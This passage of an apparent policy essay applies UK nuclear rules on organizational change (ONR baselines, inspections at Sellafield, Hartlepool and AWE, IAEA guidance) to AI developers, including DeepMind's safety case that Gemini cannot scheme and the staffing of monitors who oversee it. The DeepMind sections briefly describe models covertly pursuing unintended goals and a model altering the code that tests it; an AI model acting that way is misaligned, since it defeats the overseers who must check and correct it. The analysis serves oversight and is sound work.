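A large site makes many small organizational changes, and a full assessment of each would take up the time of the people whose capacity the procedure is supposed to protect. ONR therefore expects the effort to be proportionate to the harm a change could do. A line manager might approve a trivial change after a brief check. Low-hazard sites can use a simpler process. New operators, whose structures change quickly as they grow, can use a flexible one, though ONR usually wants to see it working for about a year before it grants a licence. The Safety Directors Forum notes that delay can also do harm, because slow changes can add to stress and workload, and a long wait between announcement and implementation can damage morale.

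Proportionality works only if people classify changes honestly, and the person who proposes a change usually wants a low category. The independent check helps, but it cannot catch a change that nobody submits. The industry guide acknowledges that companies still carry out "many retrospective MOCs", which are assessments of changes they have already made or begun. It attributes these to senior managers who do not understand the procedure or their own part in it, and recommends that companies count such cases when they review how well the procedure works. The guide gives no figures, but the admission is credible because it comes from the industry itself.

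The same guide warns that adding compliance after the fact encourages a culture of appearing to comply rather than following the spirit of the requirements. It recommends making the baseline useful to managers for ordinary purposes, such as planning recruitment and training successors, so that they have their own reasons to keep it accurate. This seems sensible, but it depends on the senior managers who, according to the guide, often bypass the procedure.

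### What inspectors have found

On October 8, 2025, two inspectors examined the facilities at Sellafield that handle special nuclear materials. According to ONR's *Sellafield* (2025), they rated compliance with licence condition 36 Green, which means no formal action. They found that the company understood its baseline and was managing changes adequately, apart from a minor lapse in updating agreements on sharing resources between plants. They also advised it to keep monitoring fatigue, because staff were working excessive hours.

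A Green rating means that the company was following its arrangements in the records the inspectors sampled. It can't show how much safer the condition makes the site, and there is no obvious comparison group because every UK nuclear site licence contains the condition.

Sellafield's board has also abandoned a planned staff cut. Civil Service World's *NAO* reported that the National Audit Office found the company had committed to reduce its headcount from 11,600 to 9,100 by 2031. The board dropped the commitment after "serious concerns" about the workforce's "diminishing capability" to operate facilities safely and maintain them, and raised the authorized headcount from 11,200 to 12,000. It is unclear whether licence condition 36 played any part. The company had not produced a workforce plan that showed it was on course to make the cut, so it seems to have set the target before doing the analysis,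 much as British Energy did.

ONR found the process working less well at Hartlepool, a former British Energy station that EDF had taken over. ONR's *Planned Licence Condition 36* (2021) describes a two-day inspection that ended in an Amber rating, meaning the company must improve. All the station's assessments of organizational changes that year had shortcomings, and most fell well below the company's own standards. The inspectors interviewed several people with roles in the process, and none understood it well enough. These people could still explain the purpose of each change and the reasoning behind it, so the changes may have been better than the paperwork suggested.

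The station could not justify its baseline either. The inspectors judged that it had the capability to meet current safety needs, except in the department that managed training and corrective actions, but that the organization was under significant stress. An inspection at Hinkley Point B two weeks earlier had produced similar findings, and ONR concluded that the fault lay in EDF's arrangements for all its stations. More than twenty years after the British Energy audit, the duty to have a procedure had not ensured that people could use it, though it had made the failure easier to find. At Hartlepool, three people with access to the baseline and a year's change assessments found serious weaknesses in two days. NII's 1999 audit had taken a much larger team, although it covered broader questions.

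Enforcement can be slow. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, had failed to fix its handling of organizational change despite targeted inspections, advice and an enforcement letter. In June 2019 ONR served it with two identical improvement notices, one for each licensed site. ONR's *Improvements required at AWE* (2019) said the problem posed no immediate risk to nuclear safety but could affect it later, which was also the regulator's reasoning in 1999.

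AWE had until January 2021 to comply. ONR moved the deadline to December, citing good progress, the pandemic and a government decision to change how the company operated (*AWE Improvement Notices extended*, 2021). In October, according to ONR's *LC36 Compliance Inspection* (2021), AWE had still not finished its baseline, so its assessments of proposed changes might leave out safety roles that nobody had listed.

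ONR's *Compliance with meeting the requirements of LC36 Improvement Notices* (2022) reports that AWE had not fully met the notices, but ONR thought a second extension would be disproportionate and chose a letter of advice instead. By then, AWE's improvement plan and its handling of the four changes the inspector sampled were adequate. AWE was improving, and a tougher penalty might have encouraged it to rush the documents, though a critic could call the decision lenient.

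The final follow-up came in January 2023, three and a half years after the notices. ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2023) gave AWE a Green rating for better arrangements, oversight and compliance, but the maintenance department could not show that its baseline included all the relevant staff or how it was dealing with known weaknesses. ONR opened a new issue on this. Two years later, ONR (2025) recorded that AWE had still not decided which committee should review proposals for organizational change.

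## International nuclear guidance written after electricity markets were opened to competition

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many governments ended the monopolies under which electricity companies had sold power at regulated prices. A monopoly could usually recover its costs from its customers, but a company in a competitive market had to sell at the market price regardless of its costs. Nuclear operators had little room to cut costs because they had already spent the money to build their reactors. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004), companies often saw staffing as a cost they could control, and they considered smaller workforces, new structures, different shift patterns, new technology and more contractors. British Energy was an early case of a problem that regulators in many countries expected to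 face.

Reorganizing can also make a plant safer. IAEA's *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) says that better work planning, for example, can shrink the maintenance backlog and so reduce equipment failures. The same report warns that workers under economic pressure may break safety rules in a misguided attempt to save their company money. In *Safety and Deregulation*, notes for a talk, IAEA deputy director general Taniguchi (2002) asked whether safety and performance could keep improving together. One possibility he listed was that better performance was using up the safety margin.

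### What each document added

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, wrote the 1999 report. It came out three months before the British Energy audit and argued that operators should assess organizational changes in advance, as they did with engineering changes. Like the later UK guidance, it covered the transition as well as the final structure, and it called for a further review of any significant departure from the transition plan.

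In 2001 the IAEA turned the idea into a 64-page manual for senior managers, *Managing Change in Nuclear Utilities*, based on practice in many countries. *Managing and Leading Organizational Change*, a set of slides by the IAEA specialist Pyy, reduces the manual's process to five steps: identify the need for a change, evaluate the proposal, plan it, carry it out, and monitor and learn from it.

In 2003 the advisory group published INSAG-18, *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry*, a 12-page report for senior regulators, boards and executives. According to the IAEA's record, it opens by describing a period of "unprecedented change" in the industry and insists on very high standards of safety during and after a reorganization. Its central argument is the same analogy with engineering changes. The industry already had well-established principles for those, and INSAG-18 argues that similar principles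 should apply to organizational changes. According to Pyy's summary, boards remain responsible for safe operation, and both they and the regulators must be convinced that safety has received enough priority. The board's responsibility matters because it can commit a company to large staff cuts before anyone at a power station has worked out what they would mean.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2004 paper for regulators grew out of an international workshop that the agency held in 2001, and gave the consensus of specialists in human and organizational factors. They recommended a procedure much like the UK's, which is unsurprising because the main author, Craig Reiersen, worked for the UK inspectorate NII. Specialists from other countries found the British approach reasonable, but their agreement is not independent evidence that it works.

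The main new element in the paper was its attention to the harm regulators can do. A regulator that examined every proposal would waste effort and disrupt the company's management. If it answered slowly or vaguely, it would prolong the uncertainty of staff already worried about their jobs. And if it became too involved, the company might stop treating the change as its own responsibility.

The IAEA's *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014) replaced the 2001 manual and extended it from power plants to all nuclear facilities. It includes a short screening checklist. Managers use it to check whether a change involves a post that could affect safety, such as that of a reactor operator, maintenance worker or emergency team member, and whether it would reduce the number of such posts or the people in them, or significantly alter their duties. If so, the change may need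 a more detailed assessment.

Most of the other additions concern how people behave during a reorganization, and some of this is general management advice that fits safety work poorly. For example, the guide's tactics for dealing with resistance include neutralizing objectors by giving them a role in the decision, and threatening them with financial penalties. But someone who resists a change may have noticed a real risk. At British Energy, managers' objections had sometimes led to smaller cuts. The guide also recommends job security as a way to keep experienced people, but this advice is of little use when the planned change is a round of redundancies.

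### How far the engineering analogy holds

A company can describe an engineering or organizational change in advance, grade it by the harm it could do, have someone independent check it, and review the result. Engineers who propose to replace a pump use the existing pump to show why the change is necessary and how to make it safely. The organizational baseline serves the same purpose for a proposed reorganization.

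The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency held a workshop on plant modifications in October 2003 because some modifications had led to incidents and some of the processes for managing them had proved weak, according to its report *Safety of Modifications at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005). Companies that copied these processes for reorganizations could therefore expect to miss some problems, even if reorganizations were exactly like plant modifications.

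The analogy with technical modifications is imperfect because people react to being reorganized. Announcing that a pump will be replaced does not affect how it works, but announcing a reorganization may cause an engineer to lose motivation or start looking for another job. Pyy writes that companies cannot handle organizational changes as simply as technical ones, and that some organizational changes "may leave permanent scars". The slides show effectiveness dropping during the transition, then recovering but possibly continuing to fluctuate. They also include the claim, without a source, that two out of three organizational changes fail. If announcing a reorganization can drive people away, the company needs to assess the risk before the announcement, but it also needs to consult the staff who know the work. The guidance does not fully resolve this conflict.

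The effects can also take much longer to appear. Engineers can usually test a new pump before relying on it, but the loss of a specialist may not matter until a rare problem comes up years later. By then, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out, the company may have made several other changes and be unable to separate their effects. Like ONR, the agency recommends leading indicators, such as the share of maintenance jobs done right the first time and how much peer reviewers comment on safety cases. The company has to choose indicators that suit the risks of the particular change, because general measures may not be sensitive enough. The IAEA had warned in 1999 that once the signs of decline are clear, it is often too late to avoid serious problems. It describes a plant declining from over-confidence to complacency and then to denial, when managers reject the findings of their own auditors.

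A reorganization is also harder to reverse than an equipment change. If a new pump fails, engineers may be able to put the old one back. If a reorganization fails, the agency suggests hiring contractors temporarily, bringing back retired staff or restoring the previous management structure. These measures can fill the posts again, but they may not bring back a team whose members have taken other jobs. Because a company can't test a reorganization as thoroughly or undo it as easily, it has to rely more on analysis beforehand and on keeping people until their successors are ready.

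An unexpected resignation resembles the failure of a component more than a modification. The agency does not expect companies to run a formal change procedure for resignations and strikes, but they should have arrangements to keep safety work going. The procedure does apply if the company then decides to leave the post empty or divide up its duties. Engineers prepare for component failures by providing backups, and the equivalent here is a second person who can do the work. IAEA (2017) similarly applied defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection against accidents, to the institutions responsible for nuclear safety.

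### Requirements, and who has to agree

The IAEA's safety standards bind only its own programs, and their main users are regulators elsewhere. Under its 2006 requirements, operators had to classify every organizational change by its importance to safety, justify it, and plan, monitor and control it so that it did not compromise safety. In 2016 the IAEA replaced this with a requirement to identify changes that could have significant implications for safety and analyze them appropriately. The new version does not require a justification for each change, but it explicitly includes the cumulative effects of minor changes, so a company cannot meet it by analyzing each one separately.

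A supporting IAEA guide goes further and rules out any reduction in safety during a reorganization, even a brief one. Pyy's slides quote this with "(!?)" after it, understandably, since they also show effectiveness falling during a transition. The 2014 IAEA guide is more workable because it lets a company accept a temporary reduction with appropriate justification and approval.

International bodies left open whether a regulator should approve changes or only monitor them. In 1999 the advisory group wanted operators to keep the regulator fully informed of changes that could have significant effects, so that it could assess them independently and intervene if necessary. It did not want regulators to control safety management directly. Five years later, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency noted that some regulators might require their agreement before major changes, as the UK does for its top category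 of changes. It thought the right approach depended on a country's laws, whether its licensing system worked by granting permission or by prescribing detailed rules, and whether the regulator had enough staff qualified to assess reorganizations.

The case for prior agreement is that a regulator that only monitors changes may find a problem after the people who could fix it have left. But a regulator without the right specialists would cause delay and might agree to changes it did not understand. The weaker the regulator's expertise, the more sense it makes to require the company to do the analysis and keep a record that others can inspect.

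*Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) compares the nuclear rules with British rules for other dangerous industries. In 2003, HSE published guidance for employers with major hazards, including chemical, oil and gas sites. It has three steps: getting organized for the change, assessing the risks, and carrying out and monitoring the change. The guidance is not backed by an equivalent of licence condition 36, but offshore operators must revise their safety case after a significant organizational change. Chemical sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must likewise revise their safety report if a change in management, staffing or the use of contractors could significantly affect how they prevent major accidents. These rules are a closer model for AI developers than the nuclear rules because they require operators to revise their safety argument without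 giving the regulator control over the reorganization.

Tait and Whitehead's account of the railways suggests that rail also had a strict framework for organizational change, although they conclude that only the nuclear industry has one. When they wrote, rail operators had to follow a European method for any significant technical, operational or organizational change. Experts judged significance by how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change was, and how hard it would be to monitor or reverse. They also had to consider recent safety-related changes together, including those they had judged insignificant. If they decided a change did not qualify for the full risk assessment, they had to record why. This method takes account of the features that make organizational changes different from engineering ones.

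### Accidents that followed a reorganization

Tait and Whitehead, two safety engineers at the consultancy Atkins, also reviewed accidents in several industries. One was at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where the operating company, Esso, had moved experienced engineers off site to cut costs and redefined its supervisors' responsibilities, both without an adequate risk assessment. The plant was complex, and the remaining operators needed experienced help when something unusual happened. In September 1998 a vessel fractured and released gas, which caught fire and exploded. Two people died, and the natural gas supply stopped for two weeks. The official inquiry blamed inadequate knowledge and training among operators and supervisors.

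The accident at Tokaimura in Japan had a more direct link to competition in electricity. Deregulation had put the uranium processor JCO under severe commercial pressure, and the company restructured about a year before the accident. A special crew was given more work and had to start night shifts, then lost its most experienced member to a health problem. The remaining members were mostly inexperienced, and pressure from management made them want to finish quickly. On September 30, 1999, workers poured uranium solution directly into a precipitation tank, bypassing equipment meant to prevent a nuclear chain reaction. They poured in several times the permitted amount, and a chain reaction began. Three workers suffered acute radiation syndrome.

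The Paks nuclear power plant in Hungary contracted out the operation of its fuel-cleaning system in 2000, but the job in 2003 was much larger. Because the work was outsourced, the plant's own reactor operations staff did not develop, review or approve the cleaning procedures. In April 2003 the contractor's cleaning tank did not cool the fuel adequately, and 30 fuel assemblies overheated within hours. When the lid opened, cold water rushed in and badly damaged all 30. A company that had assessed the outsourcing in 2000 would have needed to assess it again when the job grew.

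In each case the reorganization could plausibly have contributed to the failure, but it is difficult to say how much. Tait and Whitehead describe the changes at Longford as only a "possible contributing factor" in their summary, although they are more definite in their full account. For Tokaimura, they list poor regulatory oversight as another cause. The connection is less clear for the Hatfield rail crash of 2000, which killed four people. The privatization of British Rail had divided responsibility for trains, track and maintenance among many companies, and communication had suffered. But people already knew about the metal fatigue in the rails, and the review does not establish why nobody had installed the replacement rails.

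All of this evidence is retrospective. Investigators started with an accident and looked back for causes, and Tait and Whitehead then chose accidents that illustrated their point. They report that failures in managing organizational change preceded every one, as one would expect from accidents chosen this way. Reorganizations are also common. If 80% of large operators reorganized in any three-year period, about 80% of accidents would happen within three years after a reorganization even if reorganizing had no effect on safety.

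The accidents show how a reorganization can remove something that safety depends on, but not how often this happens. That is enough to justify a quick check before a reorganization. To justify a costly procedure for every change, one would want to compare sites that reorganized with similar sites that did not, or reorganizations that companies assessed in advance with ones they did not. Serious accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome in such a study, so it would have to use measures such as maintenance backlogs and the quality of safety cases.

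At least one study of a reorganization did not start from an accident. *The Path to a New Organisational Structure* (Wahlström, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2003) describes the thinking behind a large restructuring at the Swedish nuclear operator OKG and draws some first lessons from it. Two of the four authors worked for OKG, and they wrote about a year and a half after the change, which may have been too early to see slower effects.

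## Google DeepMind's published safety case and the safety roles it depends on

To assess a reorganization in advance, a company has to know which people its safety argument relies on. Nuclear operators record this in a baseline. An outsider can try to do the same for an AI developer only if the developer has published its argument in some detail, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

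DeepMind argues that Gemini, as used inside the company, almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how the company runs and oversees it. The argument holds if the model lacks either one, and Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tests of both. DeepMind therefore did not have to show that Gemini's goals were good, which would have been much harder.

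### The outside review

In April 2026 a team of six published its assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the whole team. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

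The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield had helped devise. Some of the team had not worked on safety cases before.

They found DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms matter less if it was only research, since a research paper need not describe how a company governs itself. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

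### Why testing the model is not enough

In an argument that bears directly on organizational change, the reviewers contend that product assurance, meaning evidence about the model itself such as test results, cannot alone justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Companies in aviation or nuclear power must also show that their processes and organization are sound. The reviewers identify four ways a safety case without evidence about processes and organization can fail, and they consider any one of them enough to undermine confidence in a deployment.

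A company may lack change control, the process of tracking changes to a model and deciding which tests to repeat. This process is needed because developers keep updating a model between major releases, and test results for one version do not automatically apply to the next. The reviewers cite the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 by sending out a faulty update to a product it had already validated.

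The testing software may also be unreliable. A model that employees use for programming might be able to alter the code that tests it, so the reviewers want someone independent to verify that code.

Tests of a model also don't show whether the company will keep overseeing it properly. DeepMind had listed the economic incentive to reduce oversight as a defeater, since a developer might save money by watching AI agents less closely than it watches employees. The reviewers expect this pressure to grow, because people probably won't be able to check all the work that AI systems produce, and they check less once they trust a system. The reviewers found no commitment or governance structure in the safety case to counter the incentive. They think a developer needs defined routes for escalating concerns and someone with the authority to veto a deployment.

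The last gap is staff competence. Safety-critical industries require companies to show that people in safety roles are competent, and the reviewers say that no comparable framework exists for AI safety evaluation. To show that one is needed, they cite two weaknesses that DeepMind admitted. It advised readers to take its human comparison results "with a pinch of salt" and called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers think a competence process should have caught such problems before anyone used the results as safety evidence. This is a weak example, because DeepMind's staff had evidently noticed the problems themselves and reported them, as competent staff should.

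None of this establishes that DeepMind lacks change control, governance or competent evaluators. The reviewers read published documents and did not inspect the company. They say their objections show only that the safety case does not yet justify its conclusion, and that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### The people behind an inability argument

DeepMind's argument that Gemini is incapable of causing harm depends on many people even after testing is over, because of how DeepMind decides how much stealth is dangerous. It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. If the company watches its models less closely than its employees, a less stealthy model could do damage, and Gemini's poor scores would no longer be enough to show that it is incapable of causing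 harm.

The argument therefore depends on the people who check the code the model writes, respond to alerts and can cut off its access. The reviewers could not tell from the paper who these people were, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

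Suppose a developer halves the number of people who review AI-written code while the model doubles its output. Each reviewer then has four times as much to check. The model and its test results haven't changed, but the premise that the company oversees the model as closely as it would an employee may no longer be true.

The outside reviewers suggest that DeepMind could limit its claim to an environment with specified oversight, and that nobody should apply the safety case where that oversight is missing. This would address the problem, since cutting the oversight staff would then trigger a reassessment. The reviewers do not draw this conclusion themselves. Their examples of events that should prompt re-evaluation include model updates, jumps in capability and changes in the scope of deployment, but not reorganizations.

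The case also relies on people who can judge whether its test tasks resemble real scheming. DeepMind expected the case's conclusion to hold in the near future despite the defeaters it had listed, so someone has to decide when that period is over. Some of the necessary knowledge may not be in the document. Before they started, the reviewers asked Mary Phuong, the paper's first author, what the top-level claim was meant to cover, but someone who inherited the safety case after its authors had left could not ask them.

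### DeepMind's public position

In February, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that when a model reached a critical capability level, a corporate governance body would review its safety case. General release would go ahead only if that body approved, and the company would keep updating the safety case afterward. In September, the company said it was extending these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

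Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The company's earlier technical report on Gemini 2.5 described a Responsibility and Safety Council that informed release decisions. The forum may have replaced the council or may work alongside it. DeepMind evidently has a procedure through which it can refuse a release, though the safety case did not rely on it.

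Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared ten days before the date on the outside review. Under the framework, the company repeats its full assessment of dangerous capabilities if a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities that the company believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A new version with the same capabilities would therefore not need a full assessment, even if the people who monitored the previous version had left.

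The framework also has a new section on governance, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, calls thin. The section states that the company allocates responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but according to the commentary it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework is more concrete about security. Its examples of measures against the misuse of powerful models include dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. DeepMind can therefore specify a team and its hours in writing when it considers them necessary, and it could presumably do the same for the people who oversee its models.

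### How to build a baseline

Under ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), a company starts by listing the activities that could harm safety if people did them badly or not at all. These include advice, checking and governance as well as work on the plant. An organization chart shows only work already assigned to someone, so starting from it would be easier but could miss some of these activities.

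The company then identifies the roles each activity requires and the skills each role needs. A role is a particular responsibility, and a post is a position on the organization chart that can combine several roles. The person in a post must have enough time for all its roles, and nobody should both carry out an activity and oversee it. Seniority doesn't decide who belongs in the baseline, because a maintenance worker can affect safety as much as a manager. The Safety Directors Forum still limits who is included. For example, caterers feed the people who do safety work, but including them would divert attention from more important roles.

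ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023) tells inspectors to check that a company has enough people for the scenario that makes the greatest demands on staff. A lesser problem can take more work than the most dangerous fault if there is no clear procedure for it and people have to make more decisions. The company also allows for leave, training and sickness by applying a utilization factor, the share of working time for which a person is available.

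The baseline has to describe a fully capable organization. Companies also need to know the minimum number of people who can keep a plant safe on a bad day, but according to the Safety Directors Forum, no company can keep operating with only that many people.

The company then looks for weaknesses, such as skills that only one person has, roles that contractors fill, and groups of specialists who will retire around the same time. It should have a plan for each weakness, such as training a successor. Some nuclear companies also interview long-serving staff before they leave, to record what they know.

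Finally, the company must justify the result, because ONR does not assume that current staffing is adequate. An established operator can show that its backlogs, working hours and quality of work have remained acceptable with that number of people. A new operator has no such record, so it compares itself with similar sites and analyzes the work from first principles. Exercises can then test whether the planned number of people can cope.

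ONR doesn't expect a detailed analysis of every task, because that would be impractical, but it is wary of rules of thumb. For example, some analyses treat a workload of 50 to 80% as acceptable, but ONR says such ranges have no empirical basis.

### An illustrative baseline for an AI developer

A hypothetical developer has one frontier model in service and another in training. The table lists the four claims in its safety case. The claim about versions comes from the outside reviewers' point about change control. All the numbers are invented.

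| Claim in the safety case | Functions | Roles | Authority | Computing resources | Minimum cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent staff tested the model for dangerous capabilities | Design and run tests; judge the results | Specialists in biology, cyberattacks and deception; an independent checker | Can require more tests before release | 270 chips for the two weeks before release | Two people per specialty; a checker from outside the team |
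| The tests apply to the version in service | Track changes; decide which tests to repeat | Change controller; test engineer | Can hold back an update | 30 chips available at any time | Two people trained for each role |
| Staff monitor how people use the model | Read flagged conversations; respond; maintain the monitor | Reviewers; investigators; engineers | Can suspend accounts and restrict features | Enough to run the monitor on all traffic | 11 reviewers, at least one always on duty; two investigators; two engineers |
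| Someone can stop a release | Weigh the evidence; decide; carry out the decision | Decision-maker; deputy; release engineer | Can delay or withdraw a model without the product division's consent | Access to the release system | A decision-maker and a release engineer always reachable within an hour |

The number of reviewers needed depends on how much they have to read. Suppose the monitor flags 300 conversations a day and each takes ten minutes to read. That makes 50 hours of reading a day, or 350 hours a week. Reviewers are paid for 40 hours a week, but at 80% utilization each is available for 32, so the reading requires 11 reviewers. A team of that size can also keep one reviewer on duty day and night, which takes six people because a week has 168 hours.

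If two of the 11 reviewers leave, the team has only 288 hours a week. Unless the remaining reviewers work overtime or read faster, about 370 flagged conversations a week go unread, although the developer can still truthfully say that it has a monitoring team.

Suppose a new jailbreak triples the usual number of weekly flags. The work would rise to 1,050 hours a week, and the developer would need 22 more trained reviewers. It probably won't employ them permanently, but it can decide in advance whom to borrow, which flags can wait, and when to restrict the feature under attack. ONR likewise lets a licensee handle a staff shortage by reducing or delaying work.

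The nuclear guides on baselines deal with people and skills, so the column for computing resources is an addition. It is needed because even skilled testers cannot run tests without chips. Suppose one full set of tests takes 20,000 chip-hours and the developer runs it three times before release, with another 50% for investigating odd results. The total is 90,000 chip-hours, so finishing in two weeks (336 hours) would take about 270 chips running continuously.

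The developer would then compare the table with its staff. It might find that only one person can judge the biology tests, in which case it would need a successor or an outside expert on call. It might also find that, although every post is filled, the person who can stop a release is responsible for meeting launch dates, and so would be both carrying out the launch and overseeing it.

A table like this could make the initial check of a reorganization quick. If the developer moves its testers to another division but they keep their specialists, chips and power to demand more tests, the claim about testing probably still holds. If it moves the monitoring team into customer support and the reviewers now need a sales manager's permission to restrict a feature, they have lost the authority that the safety case gave them. The developer should then recheck the claim about monitoring, even if it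 kept all 11 reviewers.

The developer could also test the table by simulating a serious jailbreak late on a Saturday and measuring how long it takes someone with the authority to restrict the model to do so. An exercise cannot show whether the safety case made the right claims. If the safety case overlooked an important danger, a baseline derived from it will not include anyone to deal with it.

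### What others have proposed

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has written a template that developers can adapt into a safety framework (METR, 2025). The template has headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate evaluation resources, defined responsibilities and resource allocation. These correspond quite closely to the columns of the table. METR based a later version mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It cautions that it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

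A general template can hardly specify how many reviewers a company should employ, because the number depends on how many people use its model and what the company promises in its safety case. But it is difficult to check whether resources are "adequate" unless someone has written down what they must be adequate for. If the developer in the example gave its testers 100 chips, a critic could use the calculation to show that they would need more than five weeks to finish the planned tests.

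Another approach is to promise safety work a fixed share of the company's resources, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to one research team. A share is easy to state and remember, and it may suit open-ended research, whose computing needs nobody can calculate in advance. For tests before a release, the timing of access matters more than the share. A team could receive its full share over a year and still have to wait for chips during the two weeks before a launch.

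The proposals about authority are closer to the last row of the table. The outside reviewers want someone to hold a veto, and the GovAI commentary raises the question of who at DeepMind can block a deployment. Neither proposal requires a deputy. But if a company's only veto holder resigns shortly before a launch, the company has the same problem British Energy had with its single experts, and less time to solve it.

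### Roles that keep changing

An AI developer could object that its safety work changes too quickly for a fixed list of roles. A test that matters now may be useless in a year, and the team that designed it may have moved on. DeepMind's framework partly supports this objection. The company writes that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a given level of capability. The company would then struggle to know much earlier which people it will need.

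ONR has faced a milder form of this problem with companies that are building new nuclear plants. Their staff and structure change as they move from design to construction to operation, and ONR accepts that a single fixed baseline may not suit them. It expects each company to link its staffing to its program of work, so that a valid baseline exists at every stage. The company can write a series of baselines, with hold points between stages to confirm that it has the necessary skills before continuing.

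A developer could do this for each model. During the model's training, the developer needs testers but has no customer conversations to review. Before employees start using the model, the developer needs people to check the code the model writes and watch what it does. Before public release, the 11 reviewers must be in place and trained. If hiring and training them takes three months and the release is four months away, recruitment has to start within a month. At a hold point before release, the developer would then check whether the reviewers are ready as well as whether the model has passed its tests.

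The same approach could help when a developer has to change its argument. DeepMind's framework now tracks whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that it might significantly undermine human control. When a model approaches this level, DeepMind can no longer rely on the argument that the model lacks those abilities, and will have to depend more on monitoring. It could start building up its monitoring team when it gets the early warning, so that the staff are ready before the old argument fails.

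The comparison with new nuclear plants has limits. A company building a reactor knows years in advance that it will need operators, whereas an AI developer may learn from a test result that it needs a new kind of specialist within weeks. If it can't find one in time, it has to delay the release or accept a gap in its safety argument. ONR also wants each department's functions defined clearly enough to leave no room for improvisation in normal conditions. AI safety work is still partly research, and following this rule would probably make that research worse.

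Functions change more slowly than methods, though. However the tests change, a developer will still need someone to test for dangerous capabilities and someone able to stop a release for any reason. It can keep those responsibilities fixed while letting specialists change their methods. ONR expects licensees to review their baselines at least once a year. A developer that releases several models a year would need to review its baseline more often, perhaps at every major release, which seems manageable if the baseline is a few pages long.

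### What a list of posts leaves out

The other objection is that safety depends on how people behave and what their employer rewards, which no list of posts can capture. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the lessons of past disasters to AI and argue that safety emerges from the whole system of people, incentives and technology, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its booster seals could fail, but the organization did not act on what they knew. A baseline might still have shown a qualified person in every relevant post at NASA.

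A baseline can even make things worse. Kroll and colleagues warn that people may come to perform risk management for its own sake, whether or not it reduces risk. A developer could name someone for every post in the table and show it to regulators while everyone in those posts understood that delaying a launch would end their careers.

The objection shows that a baseline is not sufficient, but a company may still need one. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend dedicated high-level safety roles, along with incentives for "curmudgeons", people who criticize everything. Openness also cannot make up for missing expertise. NASA failed to act on what its people knew about the danger. At British Energy, inspectors saw no suppression of concerns, but the company was running out of people with the expertise to recognize a danger.

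The UK nuclear industry tries to address both problems. The Safety Directors Forum counts a strong safety culture as part of a company's core capability, along with its technical skills, and suggests tracking staff surveys, morale and anonymous reports of concerns. These measures are hard to interpret. For example, a rise in anonymous reports may mean that conditions are getting worse, or that more people now believe someone will listen.

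An AI developer could look for more direct evidence in its own release decisions by checking what happened when safety specialists asked for more time before a launch. If the date never moved, their concerns may have proved minor each time, or their formal authority may have no effect in practice. The reasons managers recorded at the time should help show which.

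## OpenAI in 2024: the end of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams

In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the risks of future AI, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October. A baseline like those nuclear operators keep would have recorded what each team contributed to OpenAI's safety argument. Outsiders have to work this out from announcements, resignation statements and leaks.

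### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, announced a team to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Developers trained models partly on human judgments of the models' behavior, and OpenAI expected this method to fail once AI systems became too smart for people to supervise reliably. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast computing power to have it do much of the work. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem.

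The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* describes three safety teams. Safety Systems worked on the models customers were using, Preparedness evaluated frontier models, and Superalignment prepared for much more capable ones.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in the board crisis of November 2023. According to sources quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, he played no part in directing the team after the crisis. In December the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. He and Leike left the company in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The Information reported that they joined the company's broader research arm.

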